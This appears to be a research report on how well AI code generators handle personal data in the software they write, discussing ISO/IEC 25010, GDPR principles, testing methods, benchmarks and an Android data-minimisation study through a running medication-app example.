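# Privacy as a non-functional requirement in AI-generated software

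## What does privacy require of software, and why is it called a non-functional requirement?

An AI code generator is a model or tool that writes software from a description in ordinary language. The term covers chat models that return a block of code and coding agents that also edit files, run commands and tests, and work through many steps on their own. App builders such as Lovable and Replit also host the applications they generate. Programmers call it vibe coding when someone builds software with these tools by describing it and accepting the result after reading little or none of the code.

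Much of this software handles personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Privacy concerns how much of this data the program collects, what it uses the data for, who can read the data, how long the program stores it and how well the program guards it. Software engineers usually class privacy as a non-functional requirement, which constrains how software does its work, whereas a functional requirement states what the software must do, such as send a reminder. The distinction matters for generated code because people who ask for an app tend to describe its functions and then judge the result by trying them out.

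Research on AI and code also uses the word "privacy" for two other questions: what a model has memorised, and what a vendor does with the code and prompts that developers send it. Public code repositories contain email addresses, passwords and medical details that people uploaded by accident, and a model trained on them can reproduce those details. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed leaks of this kind in five widely used commercial models. On the second question, *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (AL-Maamari, 2025) scored five coding assistants on their published policies and found that, in mid-2025, four trained on ordinary users' code unless the user opted out.

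Whether a model memorises data and whether its vendor keeps prompts have little effect on how a generated program treats the people whose data it will hold. A model that has memorised nothing, from a vendor that deletes every prompt, can still write a patient portal that shows every record to every visitor. From here on, this report uses "privacy" to mean how the generated program handles personal data.

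### A medication app

Suppose someone asks a code generator for an app in which patients log their medication and share summaries with a carer, with an administrator to run it. A patient lists their medicines and records each dose. A carer, such as a daughter or a home nurse, reads summaries for the patient who invited them. The administrator opens and closes accounts and keeps the service running, none of which requires reading anyone's medication log.

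| Data | What the app needs them for | Who needs to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's name and email address | Login, reminders | Patient, administrator |
| Password | Login | Nobody (the app can store a scrambled form that it can check but not reverse) |
| Medicines, doses and schedule | Reminders, log | Patient |
| Time of each dose taken or missed | Log, summary | Patient |
| Free-text notes, for example on side effects | The patient's own record | Patient |
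| Weekly summary | Sharing | Patient, invited carer |
| Carer's name and email address, and the link to the patient | Sharing | Patient, that carer, administrator |
| Record of the patient's consent to share | Sharing | Patient, administrator |

The request doesn't require a date of birth, a home address, a blood type or the phone's location. It also leaves open whether the carer should see the names of the medicines or only how many doses the patient took, and whether a log entry from three years ago is still useful to anyone. The person asking may never have thought about either question, but the code will implement an answer to both.

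### Where the quality standard puts privacy

The functional requirements are easy to identify from the request: the patient can add a medicine, the app sends a reminder, and the carer can open a summary. Anyone can check them by using the app. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (Pereira, 2026) describes non-functional requirements as constraints on how a system behaves rather than on what it computes. In this app, reminders should arrive promptly, a crash should not destroy the log, and no patient should be able to read another patient's notes. Every screen and every database query has to meet this last requirement, so it can't be implemented in a single screen.

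Pereira cites earlier survey work in which people specified non-functional requirements late and in uncertain terms. Most benchmarks for generated code measure only functional correctness. Pereira's experiment also measures performance, error handling, readability and code smells (patterns that suggest poor design), but not privacy.

The usual reference for software qualities is ISO/IEC 25010, a product quality model from two international standards bodies. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines nine characteristics, none of which is called privacy. One, functional suitability, is the capability to provide functions that meet the "stated and implied needs" of the intended users. The other eight, as listed in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, are performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety.

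The closest match to privacy is confidentiality, a subcharacteristic of security. The summary in *ISO 25010* lists security's six subcharacteristics as confidentiality, integrity, non-repudiation, accountability, authenticity and resistance. Confidentiality is the degree to which a product ensures that only authorised people can access the data. This covers who may read the data an app holds, but not whether the app should hold it in the first place. If the medication app demands a blood type at registration and then hides it from everyone except the patient, it fully satisfies the definition, whether or not it needs the blood type.

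A companion standard on measurement goes a little further. In a January 2026 draft of ISO/IEC 25023, ISO/IEC (2026) list seven measures of confidentiality, the last of which has the name "Minimization of personal data collection". Its formula is

X = 1 − A/B

where B is the number of personal data items that the product collects and A is the number of those that it does not need. The draft's own example happens to be blood type: a product that asks for it at registration and never uses it has collected an unnecessary item. If the medication app collected ten items and had no use for two of them, it would score 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, where 1 means that nothing is superfluous.

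The measure is a good addition, but a weak one. The draft recommends the other six confidentiality measures, which deal with access control and encryption, as a baseline, and makes this one optional. The formula gives a home address the same weight as a first name, and an app that collects many necessary items can also collect several unnecessary ones and still score close to 1. The hard part is deciding which items are unnecessary, which someone has to do before using the formula. The draft's security measures include one for keeping audit logs as long as required but none for deleting personal data on time. A team that took its checklist straight from ISO/IEC 25010 would check who can read the data but could easily overlook why the software holds it.

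### What the GDPR asks of code

Much of what the quality model omits appears in law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018 to organisations that process the personal data of people in the EU. Article 5 lists its principles. Some, such as the need for a lawful basis, mostly concern the organisation, but four require decisions in the code.

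*Purpose limitation* means collecting data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not later using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. The medication app holds an email address so that the patient can log in and get reminders. Adding that address to a marketing list would serve a new purpose, as would sending the list of medicines to an analytics service. In code, the principle determines which functions may read which fields.

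*Data minimisation* means that the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Principles of Data Protection*, takes this to mean that an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. *Making Web Applications GDPR Compliant* (Kalinowski, Klein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an age check. A website can ask visitors for their age, or it can ask only whether they are old enough. If the site doesn't need to verify the answer, both questions serve the purpose, and the yes/no question collects less data. The principle also applies after collection. The app can tell a carer that the patient took six of seven doses without sending the full log and its notes to the carer's phone.

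*Storage limitation* means keeping data in identifiable form no longer than is necessary for its purpose. A developer has to choose a period and write code that deletes the data when it ends. Without that code, the app keeps everything and produces no error message.

The remaining principle, *integrity and confidentiality*, requires appropriate security, including protection against unauthorised processing and accidental loss. Article 32, *Security of processing*, gives examples of this security: encryption, pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes and storing the key separately), systems that stay confidential and available, and the ability to restore data after an incident.

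In Article 25, the European Parliament and Council made the principles a design duty. "By design" means that protective measures must be in place from the moment someone decides how the processing will work, and remain while it runs. "By default" means that, unless someone changes the settings, the system processes only the data needed for each specific purpose. This limit covers the amount of data collected, the extent of processing, the period of storage and the accessibility of the data, which for a programmer are roughly the database columns, the queries, the deletion jobs and the access rules. Personal data must also not, by default, become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. A new summary in the medication app should therefore start out private, and a carer should see nothing until the patient invites them.

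A person who types a two-sentence request into a code generator specifies almost none of the software's privacy settings, so whatever the generator writes becomes the default.

These duties vary with the circumstances. Articles 25 and 32 both require the organisation to weigh the state of the art, the cost, the context and the risk, and *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, a legal analysis of Article 25, calls the result a "qualified duty". No article specifically requires an organisation to encrypt a notes column. Kalinowski and colleagues likewise say that whether a confidentiality measure is sufficient must be judged case by case. The requirements are more demanding for medication logs because they are health data, which the GDPR places in a special category with stricter conditions. Even so, reading the code is often not enough to tell whether an app complies, because compliance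 depends on what the app is for and who uses it.

The text may also change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that member states had agreed a position on simplifying the EU's data protection and privacy rules. Negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission come next. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data.

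### Who carries the duty

The GDPR puts most of this responsibility on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Under Article 5, the controller must follow the principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. Article 25 applies only to the controller. Article 32 also applies to the *processor*, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf. An app builder that hosts the medication app would probably be a processor, and would then have to provide appropriate security for the patient data it stores.

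Neither the generator nor its vendor has a comparable duty when the generator writes code. The regulation addresses software makers in recital 78, which is part of its preamble. The recital, as reproduced in *GDPR Recitals*, says that producers of applications "should be encouraged to take into account the right to data protection" when they design their products, but it does not oblige them to do so.

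Suppose a clinic nurse describes the medication app to an AI app builder and offers the result to patients. The nurse, or more likely the clinic, decides what the app is for and is the controller. The app builder chose the columns, queries and access rules, so the clinic is responsible for a design that perhaps nobody there has read. Professional developers seem to accept this kind of responsibility. *How Are We Doing With Using AI-Based Programming Assistants For Privacy-Related Code* (Madampe, Grundy and Arachchilage, 2025) surveyed 51 of them, and many said that making sure the code met privacy requirements remained their own job. Someone who has never written software may not know that anyone needs to do this.

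### Where the label fits badly

Part of privacy is functional, although it is commonly called a non-functional requirement, and Madampe and colleagues call it "a crucial non-functional requirement". Kalinowski and colleagues worked with a data protection lawyer to derive 16 requirements from the GDPR that can be checked in software. At least seven are features that a user can see: giving and withdrawing consent, getting access to one's data, correcting them, erasing them, restricting their use, moving them to another service and objecting to their use. In the medication app, these would include a switch for sharing with the carer, a button that exports the log and a button that deletes the account. A user can ask for them in a prompt like any other feature, and a tester can try them.

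Purpose limitation, minimisation, storage limitation and confidentiality are properties of how a program's features handle data, so a feature can work correctly while violating them. For example, Kalinowski and colleagues built a small blog application that sends marketing emails and put it behind RuleKeeper, a framework that compares each database request with a list of the data allowed for that purpose. For marketing, the list contained only the email address. One version of the operation fetched everything the database held on users, and another fetched only the email address. RuleKeeper blocked the first version's request. Without the framework, both versions would have supplied the address, so both would have passed a test that only checked whether the email went out.

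Developers write the framework's list of allowed data, and the list may include more than the purpose needs. Kalinowski and colleagues therefore say that they can test whether software enforces minimisation during processing, but cannot technically assess whether its developers designed it with minimisation in mind.

Even when a privacy feature is visible, users can't see everything it does. A "delete my account" button can remove the patient's profile but leave the dose history, the carer's saved summaries and a copy in the error logs. Deletion has worked as a function, and the patient sees a confirmation message, but most of the data are still stored.

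### Privacy and security

People often treat privacy as a branch of security, as the ISO model does in effect. Madampe and colleagues define privacy as "keeping data safe from unauthorised access" and attribute the definition to the GDPR, but in the regulation such protection is only part of one principle among several. Privacy and security overlap a great deal, and the easiest way to see how they differ is to compare two ways of building the medication app badly.

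One version of the app has excellent security. It encrypts everything, checks every login and shows patients only their own records. But it also requires a date of birth, a home address and a blood type at registration, records the phone's location every ten minutes, and never deletes anything. This breaks the principles of data minimisation and storage limitation even if no outsider gets in, and if an attacker or a careless employee does get past the defences, far more data will be exposed.

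The other version stores only a first name, the medicines and the dose times, and deletes each entry after 90 days. But nobody switched on row-level security, the database rules that set which records each user may read, so anyone on the internet can read every record without an identity check.

A tool that looks for security flaws has a fair chance of finding the open database. It is much less likely to flag the blood type field, because collecting a blood type isn't a flaw in the code. Recognizing the problem requires knowing that the app is meant to remind people to take their pills, which it can do without their blood type.

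## How do studies measure whether generated code respects privacy?

Researchers check generated software for privacy faults in four main ways. They search the code for risky patterns, log in as one user and request another's records, have an expert read the whole application, or probe a deployed site from outside. Each method finds different faults, so software that passes one check may still have faults that another would find.

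### Searching the code for patterns

Static analysis, which checks code for known patterns without running it, takes little effort and works well when the pattern itself is the fault. For example, every Android app ships with a settings file, and one setting lets the phone back up the app's data to the cloud. The developer can add rules that exclude some files. A scanner can detect unrestricted backup by reading the setting and looking for these rules. If the medication app kept its log on the phone and backup was unrestricted, the patient's notes would go to the cloud with everything else.

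A scanner can find a date-of-birth field and trace where its value goes, but it can't determine whether the app needs it. A reminder app doesn't need a date of birth, while an app that calculates a child's dose may need one, and the registration form could be identical in both. If no other code ever reads the field, that strongly suggests the app could do without it. If the app uses the date only to send a birthday greeting, whether it needs the field depends on whether birthday greetings are part of the app's purpose.

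The purpose therefore has to be written down before testing. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) does this for AI agents that use phone apps rather than write them. Each task specifies what the user wants done, and any personal data the task doesn't need counts as excess. One test places an optional date-of-birth field between required fields for phone number and gender, and records whether the agent fills it in. A benchmark for code generators could likewise state an app's purpose and list the data it needs, though the scores would depend on who wrote the list.

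Whether access control is correct also depends on what the app is for. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, describe a function that returns an invoice to any logged-in user who supplies its number. This is a serious fault if each invoice belongs to one account, but the same code would be correct if invoices were shared documents. They ran two static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 30 real access-control vulnerabilities from 25 open-source applications, and neither tool found any of them. Such tools can check that the code requires a login, but not whether that is the right restriction for the record it returns.

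Results also depend on which patterns a study searches for. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study from the compliance company Vanta, scored generated programs against SOC 2, a standard that auditors use to assess how companies protect data. The researchers first checked 16 programs for four kinds of insecure act and found none. They suspected that the checklist was inadequate, so they added five more classes of fault and searched the same files again. They then found three faults, one of which involved an address that returned every stored name and email.

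The pattern matcher also scored 27 of 216 items differently from an AI grader, which assessed what the code meant. The matcher's score was lower on 21 of those items, often because it searched for a literal value that well-written code had set through a variable.

### Logging in as someone else

*AuthProbe* (2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which decides whether they may do what they ask with a particular record. Testing authorization requires at least two accounts. For the medication app, a tester registers two patients, Ana and Ben, saves a note as Ana, and copies the request the app sends when Ana opens it. That request might be for note 17. The tester then logs in as Ben and requests note 17. If the app returns the note, it has checked that Ben is logged in but not that the note is his.

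This method tests what the program does, so it can be used even on unusual code. The tester still has to know the intended policy. For example, a carer whom Ana has invited should receive the weekly summary but not the note. Covering every route (an address at which the software accepts requests) is also a problem. The applications that Duarte and colleagues studied had a median of 220 routes, and one had 999.

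An app can refuse a forbidden request and still not work properly. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) tested patches that language models wrote for access-control faults. A substantial fraction stopped the attack but broke the program's functions, and some simply denied access to everyone. The researchers therefore paired each attack with a functional test. In the example, the attack test would check that Ben can't read note 17, and the functional test would check that Ana still can. They also made each attack that changes data self-contained, because an attack that deletes note 17 would disrupt the next test that needs it.

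Even a thorough set of these tests can't detect excessive collection, such as a needless blood type field.

### Reading the whole application

An expert reviewer can consider what an app is for and object to a field it doesn't need, such as blood type. This makes review the most complete of the methods, but also the slowest, since there can be a lot of code to read. In Duarte and colleagues' benchmark, the applications' server-side code had a median length of 151,000 lines.

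ABSENTIA, the system they built, automates part of the reading. It first maps the application's routes. An AI agent then takes one route at a time, works out from the surrounding code what the route ought to guarantee, and writes a request that would break that guarantee. ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 vulnerabilities, whereas an agent using the same model without this procedure found 3. An AI verifier confirmed only 51% of ABSENTIA's reports, so a person would still have to sort through them.

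I expect this approach to work less well for data minimisation. Code often shows that an invoice has an owner, which gives the agent something to check against. But if the code asks for a user's blood type, everything in it suggests that the app is supposed to collect that information.

Human checking can also be uneven. In *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?*, people rechecked every item that the pattern matcher had failed, but not every item it had passed, so some faults may have gone undetected. But human review can help explain the causes of faults. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), for instance, traced vulnerabilities to eight recurring failure modes.

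### Scanning deployed sites

Outside scans cover far more applications but in much less depth. The security company Escape scanned 5,600 public web applications, mostly built with Lovable. According to Escape's *Methodology*, the scanner looked for keys and database addresses in the code that each site sends to a visitor's browser, then checked what they gave access to. The scanner avoided anything that might damage a live site, and the company describes its results as lower-bound estimates. Most of the faults Escape found were visible without logging in.

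The sample came from launch directories, search tools and Reddit, which over-represent apps that someone is promoting. Escape also left out sites it could identify as educational or health-related, for legal and ethical reasons. That was reasonable, but a scan like this would probably have skipped the medication app and many others that hold sensitive data.

The share of sites that a scan reports as flawed depends heavily on what counts as a flaw. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) reports at least one flaw on 1,046 of 1,072 sites. The same number lacked a Permissions-Policy header, an optional instruction that limits which browser features a page may use, so this omission alone is enough to produce the 98%. A more relevant finding for privacy is that anyone could read whole database tables on 39 sites (3.6%).

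Even the 39 need some interpretation. The exposed tables that Symbiotic Security lists include payments and chat messages, which no site should publish, but also site settings and votes, which some sites may show to visitors on purpose. An outside scan also can't show when a site deletes its data or which staff can read it.

### Combining function and privacy in one score

A program that refuses every request leaks nothing and is useless, so a privacy score should also take account of whether the program works. One way to do this is the *joint pass rate*:

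joint pass rate = (tasks whose program passes both the functional and the privacy tests) / (all tasks)

Suppose two code generators each attempt the same 20 tasks. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 | 20 |
| Programs that work | 16 | 5 |
| Programs that work and pass the privacy tests | 8 | 4 |
| Joint pass rate | 8/20 = 40% | 4/20 = 20% |
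| Privacy pass rate among working programs only | 8/16 = 50% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Programs that work but fail the privacy tests | 8 | 1 |

A is twice as likely as B to produce a program that works and protects its users' data, although B looks much better when only working programs are counted. The 80% also rests on five programs, which may come from the easier tasks, with little personal data to mishandle.

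The joint pass rate is also flawed because it treats all failures alike. A program that crashes on opening will probably never hold anyone's data, while one that works but leaks data may well go into use. A produced eight programs that worked but leaked, and B produced only one. I think a study should report this number next to the joint rate, which doesn't show that A's failures are more dangerous.

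Published security results use different denominators. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) cites BaxBench, a benchmark of server programs in which attacks succeeded on around half of the *correct* programs. Kadam's own tests on another benchmark, SusVibes, found working but insecure code on about four in ten of *all* tasks. These figures could reflect the same rate of insecurity among working programs. If a generator produced working code on 80% of tasks, four in ten of all tasks would be half of its working programs.

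### What current benchmarks test

*Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) introduced RAL-Bench, a benchmark in which models recreate 38 real software projects from short descriptions. It scores five non-functional attributes (maintainability, security, robustness, efficiency and resource usage), but not privacy. Most of the projects are Python libraries and tools, such as a table formatter, so few would have users' records to protect.

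RAL-Bench measures security by running static analysis and counting the high-risk findings. If the original project has b findings and the generated version has g, the score is

S = min(1, (b + 1)/(g + 1))

This score doesn't measure whether the program works. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a very old model, scored 97% on security but only 30% on function. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best functional score, 44%, but scored only 77% on security. Code that a model never writes can't trigger a finding, so by the formula alone an empty program would score 1. Pan and colleagues describe the measure as a conservative risk signal. They report function separately from a weighted average of the five attributes, and neither number is the share of programs that pass on both.

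*WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, January 2026) is closer to what ordinary users ask for, because it uses 1,572 real requests for web applications. It scores the results with 24 metrics in nine groups. Six groups cover general quality (code quality, visual quality, content quality, performance, accessibility and maintainability), and three measure how well the functions, appearance and content match the request. None of the groups is for privacy or security. The nearest metric is "Best Practices", which checks, among other things, whether the page uses encrypted connections and makes reasonable permission requests.

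The benchmark covers only the part of an application that runs in the browser, so it has no server or shared database for a two-account test. Liu and colleagues weighted the metrics using a survey in which 141 employees of a partner company ranked them by importance. Privacy wasn't on the list, so the weights don't measure how much the employees care about it.

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of the current benchmarks to the medication app. Its 100 specifications read like requests from non-technical users, and the models build complete applications with databases and, in many cases, logins and several user roles. An AI agent tests each application by clicking through it in a browser. The benchmark reports accuracy, cost and latency but has no separate privacy score. A task sequence passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed, so an application could fail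 one step in ten, even one that checked access, and still pass. Because the agent works through the application's screens, it also wouldn't normally detect a database that outsiders can query directly.

Vanta's SOC 2 study, *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?*, considered privacy but ruled it out and scored confidentiality instead. SOC 2's privacy criteria cover notice, choice, consent and people's rights over their data, and the study treats these as commitments that an organisation makes and a generated file can't fulfil. This is only partly convincing, because Kalinowski and colleagues' list of GDPR requirements includes several that software can meet and people can test, such as withdrawing consent and exporting one's data.

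### The missing privacy benchmark

Research on privacy in code models has for years usually examined what a model has memorised. In *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models for Code*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) reviewed 146 studies of non-functional properties, collected up to February 2024. They classed 16 of them under privacy, which they defined as covering information about the model that nobody intended to disclose, such as its parameters and training data, and any personal details in that data. The definition did not cover whether the generated program protects the privacy of its own users.

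This usage has continued. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) released one benchmark for extracting training data and another for functional correctness. The leaks Ge and colleagues confirmed were also of memorised data.

Reviews of code quality mostly leave privacy out. Kadam covers 628 studies published up to October 2026 and sorts quality into correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security. These categories come from ISO/IEC 25010, which RAL-Bench also follows. The standard omits privacy, which has probably led researchers to omit it too. Few studies would have measured privacy incidentally, since only 70 of the 628 measured any quality besides the one they set out to improve.

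Six searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no benchmark that measures how often generated code both works and respects privacy. The searches didn't cover March to December 2024, so an earlier benchmark may exist. The nearest match was *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (2026), which checks generated code for data minimisation risks in 30 Android scenarios. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) tests tools that look for GDPR violations in existing code, rather than code generators.

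## Do code generators use more personal data than a task needs?

All four code generators used more personal data than their tasks needed in the most direct test so far, *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, a June 2026 study of data minimisation in Android apps by Dianshu Liao and colleagues. The researchers asked each generator for 30 apps without mentioning privacy, and counted between 46 and 59 risky practices per generator. Nearly half of these come from a single setting, and several others have more to do with security than with minimisation.

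### Where an Android app can take too much

Two of the researchers first read the data-handling parts of 1,114 open-source apps written by people, stopping when further apps showed no new patterns. They then sorted the patterns into ten scenarios across five stages of data handling.

| Stage | Risky practices |
|---|---|
| Permission control | Declaring a permission that the code never uses; asking for a permission at launch instead of when a feature needs it |
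| Acquisition | Retrieving every available field |
| Transmission | Sending out more sensitive data than the feature requires |
| Storage | Writing sensitive data to logs; leaving cloud backup unrestricted; keeping encryption keys in ordinary app storage; handling raw fingerprint or face data; storing account data unencrypted |
| Retention | Keeping data with no expiry or clean-up |

Risky and sound code can differ by a few characters. Suppose the medication app lets a patient pick a carer from the phone's contacts. In simplified code, the acquisition stage could look like either of these lines:

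```
query(contacts, columns = ALL)          // risky
query(contacts, columns = [id, name])   // sound
```

Both lines display the same names. The risky line also loads everything else in the contacts table, and later code may copy that data into a log or a network request.

For retention, suppose the carer's phone keeps a copy of the weekly summary:

```
cache.put(key, summary)                     // risky
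cache.put(key, summary, expires = 7 days)   // sound, if a clean-up job also runs
```

The study's example for transmission is a bookmarking feature. Some web addresses contain the reader's email address, which the bookmark doesn't need to work. The risky version of the code sends the whole web address to the bookmarking server, while the safer version removes the email address first.

### What popular apps do

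Liao and colleagues built a static-analysis detector to measure how common these practices are and ran it on Android apps with at least 10 million downloads. The analysis finished for 9,875 of 14,237 apps. Most of the failures were large apps that exceeded a ten-minute limit, so the results overrepresent smaller apps. The detector found at least one sign related to data minimisation in 7,548 of the analysed apps, or 76%.

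Some of these signs are of good practice, so the total doesn't mean that three quarters of popular apps break the principle. Four of the ten categories count calls to functions that delete old data, encrypt data, manage keys or check fingerprints, and many of these calls are sound. For instance, all 56 apps in the biometric category left the fingerprint or face data to Android. The four categories cover at most 885 apps, so they can't account for most of the total. Backup is by far the largest of the risky categories, with 4,577 apps (46%) allowing it without restriction. Of those, 4,345 had left Android's default in place.

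A permission that an app declares but doesn't use may be harmless. It widens what the app could do but doesn't collect data by itself. The detector flagged 1,952 apps for declaring permissions that their code didn't seem to use. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) gives some mundane reasons for this. Developers often request several network permissions together, whether or not they need them all, and forget to remove outdated ones when they update an app.

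The meaning of other signs depends on what the app is for. The social app Chatous sent its server a permanent device identifier along with the phone's language setting. The researchers object that this makes tracking possible and suggest a temporary token instead. A temporary token seems right if the identifier only labels a session, but an app might also use a permanent identifier to keep out banned users, and the detector can't distinguish these purposes.

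To validate the detector, two of the researchers decompiled up to 30 flagged apps in each category and read the relevant code. They confirmed the problem in 77% to 100% of these apps, depending on the category, including all 30 flagged for backup. The rate was lowest for unused permissions, at 23 of 30, because nobody has a complete list of which Android functions need which permissions.

These percentages show how much of the code the detector flagged was relevant, but relevant code isn't always risky. Key storage also scored 100%, although its most common use, setting up secure connections, was neutral. The researchers didn't estimate how many risky practices the detector missed, since that would have meant reading the unflagged code.

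### Thirty requests that didn't mention privacy

For the generation test, the researchers wrote three prompts for each of the ten scenarios. Each prompt described only what the app should do. One asked for an app that shows the weather near the user's current location. They gave the prompts to three models and to Cursor, a coding tool, and asked for complete applications, including the settings files. They then ran the detector on the results and checked its findings by hand.

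| Risky practice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused permission | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Permission requested too early | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Every field retrieved | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Too much data sent | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitive data in logs | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Unrestricted backup | 20 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Keys in ordinary storage | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Raw biometric data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
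| Unencrypted account data | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| No expiry or clean-up | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **46** | **57** | **59** | **57** |
| **Total without backup** | **26** | **29** | **31** | **29** |

Unrestricted backup accounts for 20 to 28 of the instances in each total. Android backs up an app's data unless the developer limits it, so a generator can make this mistake just by not adding a limit. Excluding backup instances reduces Gemini's lead over the others from at least 11 instances to at least 3.

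Biometric handling is the opposite case. Android's standard service does the fingerprint check and tells the app only whether it succeeded, so generated code would have to get the fingerprint some other way to store it. Liao and colleagues suggest that models have learned to handle security-sensitive scenarios like this one better. Android's design explains the biometric zeros at least as well, and only three of the 30 prompts targeted biometrics.

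Encryption and key storage protect data that the app already holds, and the GDPR treats them under integrity and confidentiality. Without those two categories and backup, the counts are practically the same: 21 instances for Gemini, 22 for GPT-5.2, 22 for Claude and 21 for Cursor. For every three apps, each generator produced about two instances in which the app asked for, read, sent, logged or kept more data than it needed.

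This rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary requests, because the researchers chose the prompts to involve these scenarios. The study also reports no repeated runs, so differences such as 8 retention faults versus 1 could partly be due to chance. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

In another respect, the count is too lenient, because the detector treats a permission as justified if the code uses it. For example, a weather app's location permission would pass if the app reads the phone's precise location, even though the app could ask the user to type the name of a town instead. The detector can find apps that request permissions their code doesn't use, but it is much less able to find apps whose code uses more data than the task needs.

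### Do the models amplify human habits?

Liao and colleagues conclude that language models "act as amplifiers of existing coding practices". If so, generated apps should be worse than human-written apps with the same purpose. The study can't show this directly, because it had no human-written versions of the 30 apps for comparison.

The published figures allow a rough comparison. The table below treats every instance in the generated code as if it came from a different app, which gives the highest share of generated apps that could be affected.

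| Risky practice | Popular apps | Generated apps, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted backup | 46% | 67–93% |
| Permission requested too early | 8% | 13–17% |
| Every field retrieved | 2% | 10–17% |
| Sensitive data in logs | 7% | 7–17% |
| Unused permission | 20% | 7–17% |
| Too much data sent | 9% | 3–7% |

The generated apps look worse on backup and possibly on the next three rows, but better on unused permissions and transmission. Both differences have ordinary explanations. Popular apps have accumulated old permissions over years of updates, and many contain advertising and analytics components that send data automatically. The generated apps were first drafts, written in response to prompts that made these particular mistakes likely.

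A fairer test would give the same 30 prompts to human developers and compare first drafts. If that isn't possible, small open-source apps would be a better comparison than apps with 10 million downloads. The researchers had 1,114 such small apps, but used them to identify the ten scenarios and didn't report how often each risky practice occurred. For now, the evidence supports the weaker claim that generators reproduce common human mistakes. Whether they learn these mistakes from their training data is a separate question.

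### Thirty-one guidelines and a score of zero

The researchers also turned their findings on popular apps into 31 coding guidelines. Some are specific, such as naming the columns a database query needs or defining rules for backup. Others require more judgement, such as not sending permanent device identifiers unless the app requires them. When the researchers added the guidelines to the same 30 prompts, every count for every generator fell to zero.

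Judging by this result, the models could write the sound versions once someone told them which decisions mattered.

A low score is much weaker evidence that the resulting apps use only the data they need. The guidelines and the detector come from the same list of ten scenarios, so the generators were in effect told what the detector would check. Practices outside the list can't raise the score. None of the guidelines covers what a registration form should ask, so the medication app could require a blood type and still score zero.

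The study doesn't report whether the apps worked before or after the change. An app that dropped its location feature would have fewer chances to mishandle location data. Without a functional test, nobody can calculate what share of the apps both work and pass the privacy check.

The experiment also didn't test prompts with an ordinary request such as "respect users' privacy". The nurse who wants a medication app might well add that sentence, but is unlikely to paste in 31 guidelines about Android programming. Without such prompts, the experiment can't separate the effect of mentioning privacy from the effect of supplying detailed instructions. It would have been more informative to include them, and to have reviewers who hadn't seen the guidelines judge all the apps.

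### Choosing which personal fields to use

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether a generator can leave out personal data when it's available. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to write programs that train a predictor, for example of creditworthiness or employee performance. Each prompt listed the available fields and allowed the program to use any of them. The list included sensitive fields such as race, sex and age, ordinary ones such as savings or work experience, and three meant to be useless: an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number.

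On average, the programs used a given sensitive field about 88% of the time. They used useless fields much less often. With Llama 3.3 70B, for example, the rates were 89% for sensitive fields and 11% for useless ones. In a sample that the researchers read, every program used the sensitive fields as ordinary inputs, with no special processing to make the predictions fairer.

Bui and colleagues were studying discrimination, so their result doesn't directly measure how often models use excessive data. Age may help predict an insurance charge, and someone could argue that the task therefore needs it. But the result is relevant to data minimisation because the models seem to have dropped fields that looked unhelpful and kept those that might improve the prediction, whether or not using them was appropriate. Data minimisation is stricter, as it also excludes fields that are useful but not necessary.

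The useless fields included an ID number, which is also personal data. Models can leave out something obviously irrelevant when they are given a clear purpose and a complete list of fields. The experiment didn't test what happens when someone describes an app in two sentences and the generator has to invent the fields itself.

### The medication app, field by field

Minimising personal data in the medication app requires a series of small decisions, and a detector like the one in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* could check only some of them.

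| Data | A choice that uses less | Could the detector check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth, home address, blood type | Leave them off the registration form | No |
| Carer's email address | Let the patient type it, so that the app never needs the contacts permission | Only if the app declares the permission and doesn't use it |
| Phone's location | Don't request it, since reminders depend on time | Only if the permission is unused or the app asks too early |
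| Medicines and doses | For a reminder, load the medicine's name, the dose and the time, without the notes | Yes, if the query retrieves every column |
| Times of doses taken | Send the carer "six of seven" instead of the full log | Perhaps, but someone has to decide what the carer needs |
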